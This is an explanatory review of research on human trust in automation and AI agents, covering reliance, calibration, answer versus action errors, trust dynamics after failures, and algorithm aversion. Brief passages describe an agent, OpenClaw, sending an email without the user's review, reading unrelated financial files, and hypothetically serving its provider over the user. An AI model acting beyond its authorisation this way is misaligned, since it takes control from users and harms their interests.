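# Trust in AI agents after errors, and why wrong actions are tolerated less than wrong answers

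## Trust, reliance and delegation

An AI agent takes actions on a user's behalf, such as sending messages, changing files or buying things, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns text and leaves any action to the user. Researchers studied trust in machines long before such agents existed, starting with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. They borrowed much of their vocabulary from work on trust between people in organisations.

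The same AI agent can both answer questions and take actions. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine and can read and write files, browse the web, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent searched a folder of receipts, PDFs and financial aid records for a tuition payment deadline. In another, it used meeting notes and project files to write and send an email asking a professor for clarification.

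Suppose the agent gets a date wrong in both jobs. In the first job, it tells the student that the payment is due on the 15th when the statement gives the 5th. She can check the statement, notice the mismatch and pay on time. If she doesn't check, she pays late, but the mistake does harm only because she acted on it. This is an answer error, a mistake in information or advice that the user can still reject before acting on it. In the second job, the wrong date goes into the email, and the professor may have read it before the student knows about it. This is an action error, a mistake that changes something in the world before the user has judged it.

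The distinction depends on whether the user had a chance to check, regardless of whether she did. It doesn't depend on how serious the error is, and a missed tuition deadline may well do more harm than a muddled email.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed decades of research on automation, which they define broadly as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Both of OpenClaw's jobs fit this definition. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter, because a student who has already read the tuition statement has no uncertainty about the date, and a student who pays no tuition has nothing to lose if the date is wrong.

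Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output or letting it act. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude, which affects reliance through intentions. A researcher who defined trust as the behaviour itself could not distinguish an operator who switches on the autopilot because she trusts it from one who does so because she has too much else to do.

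People can rely on something without trusting it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) opens with a Reddit user who still hands work to an AI agent but "babysits" most of its actions, because it departs from the request so often that the job takes several times longer than doing it by hand. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes a similar case between people, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. People can also rely on someone or something they do not trust because they lack alternatives.

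People can also trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A student may be quite sure that the agent could write a two-line email and still type it herself because explaining the background would take longer.

A log of how often people use an agent is evidence about their reliance on it. A questionnaire about trust is evidence about an attitude, so inferring reliance from it, or trust from the log, requires further argument.

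### Too much trust and too little

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is at the task. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of what the system can do.

The standard terms for the corresponding behaviour come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. (In current writing on AI policy, "misuse" usually means using a system to do harm, but the older sense doesn't imply bad intentions.) Lee and See give an example of each. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills,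 some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which often result from designers ignoring how rare the alarming event is. Suppose a fault occurs on one occasion in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of the occasions when nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 occasions the alarm will sound about 11 times, and about 10 of those will be false. The alarm gives the right signal 99% of the time, but an operator who learns to ignore it is reacting to a real record of false alarms, not just being stubborn. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term automation abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on the people who must work with it. Such abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse.

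Calibration gets harder when one system does many things. An agent might find the right deadline 99 times in 100 but write a suitable email to a professor only 80 times in 100, and no single level of trust can match both figures. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which a person's trust tracks a system's separate functions. They also describe resolution, which is low when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A student whose trust has low resolution might notice that the agent is worse at emails and still trust it nearly as much with them as with deadlines. Calibration also shifts over time, since trust changes with experience and software changes with each update.

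### Ability and integrity

What is trust based on? Mayer and colleagues, writing about people in organisations, reduced a long list of candidates to three grounds:

- **Ability** is the set of skills that lets the trusted party get something done in a particular domain.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any profit motive.
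- **Integrity** is adherence to a set of principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

Ability is specific to a domain, so the answer to "Do you trust them?" always depends on what they would be trusted to do. "An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" gives an example that fits OpenClaw rather well: a technically gifted employee may be trusted with analytic work but not with making first contact with an important customer.

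This account may not apply to software, because Mayer and colleagues restrict their theory to parties who seem to act with volition. They argue that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Lee and See nevertheless extend the scheme to machines, partly on evidence that people respond socially to technology and react to computers much as they react to human collaborators. They match ability to performance (what the automation does), integrity to process (how it operates) and benevolence to purpose (why somebody built it). In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) describe how an AI agent might fail on the third ground by doing the task competently but putting its provider's commercial goals before the user's interests.

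On this reading, an agent has integrity if it keeps to rules that the user accepts, and it doesn't need a conscience to do so. The most important of these rules concerns authorisation, meaning what the user has permitted the agent to do, whether stated or assumed. Mayer and colleagues held that the three grounds for trust can vary independently. Pochampally and colleagues apply this to agents, treating output quality as a matter of ability and respect for the limits of authorisation as a matter of integrity, so that an agent may do well on one and badly on the other.

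An agent that sends a polished, accurate email which the student wanted to read first has shown ability but failed on integrity. If an agent asks permission at every step and then reports the wrong deadline, it has shown integrity but failed on ability. A better language model would help prevent the wrong deadline, but might not stop an agent from sending the email without approval.

This divergence is less likely with a chatbot, because a system that only returns text has fewer permissions to exceed. It can still arise in a simple search. Several of the students were uneasy that OpenClaw had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the tuition deadline. The limits can also be unclear. One participant acknowledged having told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a human review, apparently assuming a limit that the instruction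 didn't state.

### From gathering information to acting on it

Older discussions of automation often ranked whole systems on one scale, from full human control to full automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a finer model for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages, and the suitable level of automation can differ from one stage to the next. OpenClaw's two jobs look like this:

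| Stage | Finding the payment deadline | Emailing the professor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gathering information | Agent opens the documents in the folder | Agent reads the notes and project files |
| 2. Analysing information | Agent picks out the tuition deadline | Agent works out what needs clarifying |
| 3. Choosing an action | Student decides when to pay | Agent settles the wording and the moment of sending |
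| 4. Carrying out the action | Student pays | Agent sends the email |

The student did make one large choice in the right-hand column when she decided to have an email sent, but she left everything after that to the agent.

Many action errors begin in earlier stages. If the agent misreads a meeting note at the first stage, the mistake carries through its analysis and wording into the email the professor receives. If the agent had stopped before the fourth stage, the same mistake would have been an answer error in a draft, where the student could catch it. Other action errors arise only in the last stages, such as when the agent sends a faultless email to the wrong professor, or sends it when the student would have preferred to wait.

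The remaining tasks in the study fall in between. When the agent compared three internship offers, it recommended one, which the student could ignore. When it checked a final assignment, it identified the right file, but the student still had to act on that. Planning a two-day schedule also looked like giving advice, but OpenClaw also wrote the schedule to a file in the student's directory, which surprised several participants. A user can't always tell from the request how far along the four stages an agent will go.

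### Delegation and supervision

Delegation means giving an agent the authority to carry out a task, including some choice over how it is done. Mittal and colleagues think this choice is unavoidable, because people delegate in ordinary language, which leaves most things open. "Email my professor about the project" does not specify the tone, the length, what to leave out or whom to copy in. The agent fills these gaps when it plans the task and again when it picks each action. It also chooses how to report back, and for many users the report is the main evidence of what the agent did.

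Mayer and colleagues propose that people take the risk of delegating if their trust in the other party exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation, and hold back otherwise. Perceived risk here comes from the stakes and the setting, apart from anything known about the other party. The proposal is theoretical, but it explains how a student could trust an agent equally in both jobs, yet hand over the folder search and keep the email for herself.

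Supervision is checking, approving or interrupting an agent's actions before, during or after they happen. For the email, the student could read the draft first, stop the agent partway, or look in the sent folder afterwards, which would reveal the mistake but not undo it. Supervision and trust are partial substitutes, and Lee and See observe that trust replaces supervision where direct observation becomes impractical. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a sign that a person is *not* taking the risk. By that standard, the Reddit user who babysits an agent has delegated the work but kept much of the control.

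Researchers do not all use the word "delegation" in the same way. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI on 45 scenarios from nine areas of life. They note that delegating an entire task is different from taking advice, but the scenarios they used to measure willingness to delegate range from travel booking to diagnostic suggestions based on symptoms, where the AI may only offer an opinion. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) instead counts any use of an agent that can act on external systems as delegation. That definition excludes pure advice but includes using an agent only to read a record, an operation the study classes as low in consequence.

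Figures for "willingness to delegate" can seriously mislead anyone comparing wrong actions with wrong answers. Wheeler and colleagues found people more willing to delegate travel and communication than physical or mental health. This doesn't establish that people are more relaxed about actions, such as booking flights, than about answers, such as medical advice, because the subject matter changed along with the kind of help. Interpreting such a figure first requires knowing what the AI in the scenario would have done and at which of the four stages it would have stopped.

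## How trust changes after successes and failures

A student who has just installed OpenClaw can judge it by little more than its reputation and her general attitude to software. A month later, she can also judge it by the deadlines it found, the emails it got right, and perhaps one it got badly wrong. Most experiments on trust in automation ask people for a single rating at the end, which can't show how their trust developed. Some researchers have instead asked for a rating after every trial.

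### Trust and self-confidence

In a classic experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the set-up in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Each participant ran two pumps and a heater, and could put any of them on automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

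Lee and Moray then modelled trust after each trial as a function of trust after the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a fault had occurred. The previous rating belongs in the model because people's trust carries over from one trial to the next. In a dissertation on the same kind of plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

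Whether people use a controller depends on their confidence in doing the job themselves as well as their trust in it. In later work from 1994, which Yang and colleagues summarise, Lee and Moray found that operators used automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when the reverse was true. Suppose the student's trust in OpenClaw's emails falls from 80 to 70 on a 100-point scale. She will probably go on delegating if she rates her own emails at 50, but the same fall is enough to make her write them herself if she rates them at 75.

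In Lee's dissertation, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's leaning explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators relied on the plant's automatic controllers. The leanings matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so two people with the same trust and self-confidence ratings might still rely on the controllers to different degrees.

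Self-confidence can also be badly misplaced. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that before severe accidents in the simulated plant, very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances interfered with manual control, even when staying with manual led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch from automatic to manual when faults made automatic control impossible and left them little choice.

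Losing trust in a system affects both whether people use it and how much they monitor it. Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted, rejected automation they distrusted, and monitored automation less the more they trusted it. In Lee's study, operators also monitored untrusted automation more often.

With AI assistants, too, people's decisions to delegate depend on both trust and self-confidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 US adults decided, item by item, whether to answer a question themselves or let a simulated AI answer it. They repeatedly reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right and how confident they were in themselves. The coefficients of a statistical model that included both measures imply that rating the AI ten points higher raised the odds of delegating by about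 21%, while rating oneself ten points higher lowered them by about 14%.

### Forty trials with an imperfect aid

Lee and Moray's operators met only two faults in 50 trials, and those faults may have made an impression just because they were rare. Yang and colleagues tested what happens when failures are common. Their 75 participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing what they knew about four famous people, a distraction that kept their memory of the pictures well short of perfect.

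In each of the 40 trials that followed, the screen showed two pictures, one of which the participant had seen before. The participant picked one from memory. An automated aid then recommended the left or the right picture, and the participant made a final choice and learned whether it was correct, which also revealed whether the aid had been right. Finally, the participant rated their trust in the aid on a slider from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

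The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how imperfect. Yang and colleagues found these average changes in trust from one trial to the next:

| Participant's first choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | +1.9 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | +1.2 |
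| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | −3.7 |

(Hardly anyone abandoned a choice that the aid agreed with, so the two remaining combinations are missing.)

The cleanest comparisons are between trials where the participant's own choices were the same and only the advice differed. When both choices were wrong, bad advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and good advice raised it by 1.6. When both were correct, bad advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and good advice raised it by 1.2. A failure lowered trust roughly three times as much as a success raised it. Some participants saw 12 failures in 40 trials, so the rarity of failures can't be the whole explanation.

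How reliable must such an aid be for trust to hold steady? Take the plain average of the three gains, about 1.57 points, and of the three losses, 4.3 points. If the aid is right with probability r, gains and losses cancel when

r × 1.57 = (1 − r) × 4.3

which gives r ≈ 0.73. On these figures an aid that is right 70% of the time would slowly lose trust, and one that is right 80% of the time would gain it.

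This is only an illustration, because the plain average treats the three kinds of success as equally common, and they almost certainly weren't. If most successes came when the participant had already picked the right picture, the typical gain would be closer to 1.2 points and the break-even reliability closer to 78%. Across the possible pairings of gains and losses, the break-even reliability ranges from 66% (largest gain, smallest loss) to 81% (smallest gain, largest loss).

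The sum also relies on each step staying the same size, which is hard to reconcile with people's final levels of trust. With fixed steps, 36 successes and 4 failures would raise trust by about 39 points in the 90% group, while 28 successes and 12 failures would lower it by about 8 in the 70% group. The two groups would finish 47 points apart, but they finished 25 apart, at 81.6 and 56.6, with the 80% group at 73.8. The steps probably shrank as people got used to the aid or approached an end of the scale.

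### Outcomes, and errors on easy tasks

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two medically identical patients, Mark and Brian, whom a clinical decision system wrongly classes as not needing a colonoscopy. Mark, a well-insured hypochondriac, has one anyway, and doctors remove the polyps in time. Brian can't afford one and soon learns that he has cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but Brian will probably think worse of it.

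The last two rows of the table show an experimental version of this situation, in which participants first chose the right picture and the aid then recommended the wrong one. Trust fell by 3.7 points among participants who kept their answer and by 5.0 among those who switched. An error that did no harm therefore still caused about three-quarters of the loss in trust. If the student catches a wrong deadline by checking her statement, her trust will probably fall almost as much as if she had paid late.

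Participants chose whether to give in, which complicates the comparison. They may have given in on pictures they barely remembered, or at moments when they trusted the aid more and their trust had more room to drop. An experiment that assigned the outcome at random would be a better test. Outcomes also made no clear difference after *good* advice, since the gap between 1.9 and 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that people protected their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for correcting them.

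Trust also depended on the participant's own performance. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected the participant's mistake and by 1.2 when the participant was already right. Wrong advice lowered it by 5.0 points when the participant had first chosen the right picture and by 4.2 when both were wrong, though the second difference was only marginally significant. Yang and colleagues treat this as a contrast effect, meaning that people judge the aid against their own latest performance. They consider both this and outcome bias departures from rationality.

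A picture that someone remembers unaided is probably an easy one, so correct advice about it is weak evidence of skill and wrong advice is a worse sign than usual. Someone who took this into account when adjusting their trust would show the same pattern without being biased, so it seems premature to call the pattern a bias.

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested how an automated aid's errors on easy tasks affect trust. Participants searched for targets using an aid that missed targets on easy trials for some people and on difficult trials for others. Those who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, so they performed worse overall. In a second experiment, false alarms had much the same effect as misses.

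Those participants were making an inference that works well with people, since someone who can't add single digits probably can't do long division. It works with a machine only if the same things are easy for the machine as for people. OpenClaw might misread a date printed in large type because of some quirk in the PDF, yet be good at comparing three long internship contracts. A user who concludes from the misread date that it can't compare contracts will reject good help where her own judgment is weakest.

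### The Beta model

All these findings describe averages. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that predicts one person's trust from the machine's record of successes and failures. It represents trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive quantities, α and β. Roughly, α is the weight of the favourable evidence and β the weight of the unfavourable evidence. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

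trust = α / (α + β)

The update rule is short:

- After a success, α goes up by s and β stays the same.
- After a failure, β goes up by f and α stays the same.

Here s and f are the weights that each person gives to a success and a failure. Each person also has a starting α and β. These four numbers and the machine's record determine the person's trust at every point. Guo and Yang estimate the four numbers from the person's early ratings and from ratings by people who have already used the same machine.

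The model accounts for several of the patterns above. Trust after a trial depends on trust before it, because α and β carry over. Each new event also makes a smaller difference as the total evidence grows, so trust eventually settles. For a machine with constant reliability r, it settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If the person weighs successes and failures equally, this reduces to r, so trust settles at the machine's reliability. If failures weigh more, trust settles below reliability. With Guo and Yang's illustrative values of s = 20 and f = 50, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time would settle at about 78%, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time at about 48%.

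Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had completed 100 trials of a surveillance game, steering four drones while the drones' imperfect detector warned them of threats. The model's predictions had a root mean square error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than that of Lee and Moray's older time-series model.

The participants fell into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust much as the model describes, "oscillators" had large swings in trust, and "disbelievers" trusted the detector very little throughout. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types among 130 people whose detector was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow its advice without looking for themselves. The types may not have sharp boundaries, because k-means clustering, the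 method used here to sort people, always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for. Still, the differences between people are large. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the average loss in the first of the wrong-advice rows was 4.2 points and the standard deviation was also 4.2, so some participants must have barely reacted while others lost a great deal of trust.

### Are people too hard on failures?

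The three-to-one ratio may not reflect prejudice against machines that err, because even an unbiased learner would react more strongly to failures than to successes if the machine usually succeeded.

If a learner's belief about an agent's reliability is Beta(9,1), as if she had seen nine successes and one failure, her estimate is 9/10, or 0.90. Another success raises it to 10/11, or about 0.91, while a failure lowers it to 9/11, or about 0.82. The failure moves her estimate by about eight points and the success by less than one, a ratio of nine to one, even though she gives each event a weight of one.

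She already expected a success, so she learned little from it. For any learner of this kind, the fall after a failure is α/β times the rise after a success, where α/β is the odds she gives to the machine being right. The rises and falls also balance over time, since the small rise comes nine times as often as the large fall.

Ordinary learning could produce an asymmetry of about the size Yang and colleagues found. Their average loss was about 2.7 times their average gain, and an unbiased learner would show that ratio at a trust level of about 73%. The three groups finished at trust levels of 57%, 74% and 82%. But an unbiased learner should also show a much larger ratio of loss to gain in the 90% group, where trust was high, than in the 70% group, where it was lower. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes in trust, although with 75 people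 split into three groups, they could easily have missed one.

To show bias, a researcher would need to know what each person believed before the event, how firmly they believed it, and how much their belief changed afterwards. She could then work out how much an unbiased learner with the same initial belief would change, and compare that with the actual change, separately for successes and failures. People would be biased if, for example, they changed their belief by the right amount after a success but by twice the right amount after a failure.

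Guo and Yang's weights for successes (s) and failures (f) come closer to such a test than raw steps do, because their model produces unequal steps even when s and f are equal. Guo and Yang report that f was greater than s for most people. The final ratings in Yang and colleagues' experiment also suggest that failures weighed more, since each group's trust ended below the aid's actual reliability. If trust had settled by the last trial, those ratings would imply that a failure weighed between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success.

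Both arguments treat a position on a slider as an estimate of probability, which it may not be. Nobody asked the participants how often the aid was right. In a choice between two pictures, guessing is right half the time, so someone might reasonably put an aid that is right 70% of the time at 57 on a scale that ends in complete trust. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that failures affected both trust and complacency more than correct recommendations did. This is evidence that the asymmetry exists, but not that it's irrational.

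Biswas and colleagues came much closer to the ideal test. They asked participants directly how likely the AI was to answer correctly in the next trial. Before a task began, they also asked each participant what their estimate would be if the AI's next answer were correct, and if it were incorrect. These answers show how firm the participant's belief is. Suppose someone says 70% now, 73% after a correct answer and 64% after an incorrect one. These estimates fit a Beta(7,3) belief almost exactly, as if the person had already seen ten answers. If the first answer is then wrong, an unbiased learner would lower their estimate by about six percentage points.

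Participants updated in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.52 of the correct change, depending on how strictly the researchers screened the hypothetical answers. In the example, that means a fall of about three points. Noise in the hypothetical answers would lower the estimate, so it may explain some of the shortfall. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that people generally overreact to what an AI does.

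The study doesn't settle whether people respond differently to successes and failures, because its figure combines the two. People could adjust their trust by a third of the proper amount after one and two-thirds after the other, and the average would still be half. They might also judge a person's errors by a different standard, which a study of machines alone can't show.

### Early and late failures

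Designers often assume that the first failure does the most damage, and the unbiased learner partly supports this. A failure lowers a Beta(9,1) belief from 0.90 to 0.82, but lowers a Beta(90,10) belief, which has the same average and ten times the evidence, by less than one percentage point. An early failure should therefore lower trust more at the time. Its timing should make no difference by the end, because the same numbers of successes and failures lead to the same belief in any order.

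Experiments had produced conflicting results on whether early or late failures reduce trust more. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) trace the conflict to how researchers measured trust. In one earlier experiment, people filled in a questionnaire at the end, and late failures seemed worse, perhaps because they were fresh in the memory. In another, researchers added up changes in trust during the interaction, and early failures seemed worse. But that experiment ended before people had given many ratings after a late failure, so the total included the slow recovery from early failures but missed most of the recovery from late ones.

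Ebinger and colleagues put 40 people in a driving simulator where an automated system steered and maintained the car's speed while they watched YouTube. The drivers remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. In the critical drive, which covered 33 km of motorway, the car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened about 4 and 9 km into the drive for half the drivers, and at about 22 and 27 km for the other half. The drivers rated their current trust in the system eight times over an intercom, on a scale from 1 to 7.

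Ebinger and colleagues compared the last trust rating before a failure with the rating after it. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to their prediction. Measuring the fall as a percentage was sensible because trust tends to build up during a drive, so it can fall further after a late failure.

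This is decent evidence against a large effect of timing but weak evidence against a modest one. With 20 drivers in each group and widely varying reactions, the results are compatible with an early failure reducing trust by up to about 12 percentage points more than a late one, or up to about 19 points less. Even the early failures came after a practice drive and two drives of about 15 minutes, the second in heavy rain with slight swerves towards the lane marking. The researchers told participants that each drive used a different version of the system, but people may well have carried their impressions over. A failure in someone's first five minutes with an agent could still reduce trust more than a later one.

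In the early-failure group, enough driving remained after the failures to observe trust recovering. Trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it recovered fully without any apology or new limit on what the system could do. Drivers looked at the road more after the failures, then returned to their videos.

Recovery of this kind depends on seeing the system work. The learner whose estimate fell from 0.90 to 0.82 needs nine successes in a row to return to 0.90. Participants in these experiments keep seeing successes. Biswas and colleagues, for instance, showed participants the AI's answer on every trial, even when they had chosen to answer for themselves. A student who stops letting OpenClaw write her emails no longer sees how well it writes them, so her trust in its emails may not recover even if the software has improved.

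### Carry-over between tasks

Most of the systems in these experiments did one job, but someone may use an AI agent to search a folder, plan a week and write to a professor in one afternoon. Biswas and colleagues designed their experiment around this difference. Participants spotted grammatical errors, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures, in varying order and with ten trials of each task. The same AI assisted with all three, and the researchers had scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

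Beliefs about the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. People who rated its accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three to four points higher, on average, at the start of the next. Suppose two people are about to use the same AI for the travel task. One has just done the picture questions and puts the AI's accuracy at 85%, while the other has just done the grammar task and puts it at 35%. On average, the first would expect the AI to do 15 to 22 points better at travel than the second would.

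Biswas and colleagues found that the AI's performance on one task affected participants' expectations for the next through their impressions of it. Once the researchers accounted for what a participant believed at the end of the previous task, the AI's actual accuracy on that task did not further help predict the participant's expectations for the next one. Starting beliefs were also about eight points higher for each extra point on a five-point measure of people's general tendency to trust automation.

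Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational person would fully reset their trust between tasks, so they count any carry-over as a mistake. This is probably too strict. The same system did all three tasks, and a system that is unreliable at one task may be unreliable at another. Someone who knew nothing else about the system would be right to let its performance on the first task slightly affect their trust in it on the second. The right amount of carry-over depends on how strongly the system's abilities are correlated, which the participants couldn't know. In this experiment they were uncorrelated, so the carry-over misled people.

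With OpenClaw, both trust and distrust could carry over from one task to another. If the agent gets deadlines right for a semester, the student may decide she doesn't need to read its emails before it sends them. If one of those emails then embarrasses her, she may start looking up the deadlines herself, even though the email tells her very little about how well the agent reads a tuition statement.

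## Whether machines are held to a stricter standard than people

Many writers combine three separate claims when they assume that people judge a machine more harshly than a person who makes the same mistakes.

Suppose a friend of the student emails the professor on her behalf and gets a date wrong, and on another occasion OpenClaw makes the same mistake. The student might lose confidence in OpenClaw faster than in her friend. She might have demanded a lower error rate from OpenClaw before letting it send anything. Or she might blame OpenClaw more for the mistake.

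Any of these could be true without the others. She might blame her friend more because he should have known better, but still let him write the next email because she expects him to learn from the mistake.

### Losing confidence after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence on loss of confidence. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

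In the first of their five studies, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's rank from the same facts. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result after each. Another group made 15 predictions of their own, with the same feedback. A third group saw both sets of predictions, and a control group saw neither.

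Everyone then moved on to ten more applicants and could earn a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Participants had to choose in advance whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten.

Two of the other studies used a different task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Another repeated the admissions study but had people choose between the model's forecasts and an earlier participant's, instead of their own. Human forecasters were always less accurate than the model, making 15–29% more error on the applicants and 90–97% more on the airline passengers.

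In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Watching the human perform didn't significantly reduce bets on the human. Of the participants who saw both, 83% saw the model do better. Even they bet on it less than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study that difference could have been due to chance.

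Participants relied on the model less after seeing it perform, but many still bet on it. In the larger airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to give perfect answers. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55% did if they had.

The admissions study offers evidence on whether people also judged the model's errors more harshly. Participants estimated how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the truth. The actual rates below are calculated from the average bonus each forecaster would have earned.

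| Forecaster | Estimate by people who saw no forecasts | Estimate by people who saw only this forecaster | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 46.5% | 28.2% | about 18% |
| Participant | 37.0% | 27.2% | about 14% |

Participants' estimates of the model's accuracy fell by 18 points, and their estimates of their own accuracy fell by 10. But they had expected more of the model to begin with, and experience brought both estimates closer to the truth. Even an unbiased learner would lower a higher, more inflated estimate further. In the larger airline study, both expectations roughly halved. People who had seen nothing expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly, and people who had watched it expected 15.2. For their own forecasts, the figures were 16.7 and 8.4.

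Learning of this kind can't explain people's bets, which do look like aversion. In the admissions study, participants who had seen both forecasters still expected the model to hit the target more often than they would (37% of the time, against 32%), yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. They reported almost equal confidence in the two forecasters, and across the five studies most people with equal confidence chose the human.

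Attachment to one's own judgment could also explain this, since in four of the five studies the human forecaster was the participant. In the other study, the human forecasts came from an earlier participant, and seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own judgment can't fully explain the result. But seeing the other person's forecasts also reduced confidence in that person, from 3.11 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, while seeing the model's forecasts reduced confidence in the model from 3.30 to 2.86. (If the group that saw both forecasters is included, the falls are about 0.2 and 0.4 points.) Confidence in the model fell more, even though its errors were smaller, but the difference is modest.

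### The expectation of perfect automation

In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people react harshly to machine errors because they expect automation to be nearly perfect. An error stands out because it contradicts that expectation, whereas people expect other people to make mistakes.

People expect too much of machines, but they don't expect perfection. The airline participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 61% of the states exactly right, and it got only 12% right. They also greatly overestimated their own accuracy. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed 3,086 people in Germany and found that few believed algorithms were perfect. On average, respondents thought about one algorithmic decision in four was wrong.

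Rieger and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2023 with a simulated X-ray task. Participants received advice that supposedly came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. They trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and they forgave errors by all three to a similar degree. If people had expected perfection only of the AI, they should have trusted it more than the expert at first and lost more trust in it after errors.

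*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments that suggest people use a different standard, the error they expect from a human forecaster. Participants chose between an AI and a human forecaster after learning the size of the previous error made by one or both. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error shrank, and participants did not abandon an AI whose error equalled the human's. They could still support an AI that did worse than they expected of an AI, but they turned away when its error exceeded what they expected from a human. On this account, people compare the two forecasters and update sensibly on what they learn about each.

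That account fits the group in the admissions study that watched only the model. They had learned that the model was poor at the task, but not that they were even worse. It doesn't fit the people who saw both forecasters and still bet on the worse one. The form of the evidence may matter, since a reported error makes the comparison easy, while people shown 15 individual forecasts have to work out the average themselves. The model's average miss in that study was 23 percentiles and the participants' was 27, a difference that is hard to notice by eye. But in the airline studies, the human error was almost twice the model's, and participants still became less willing to bet on the model.

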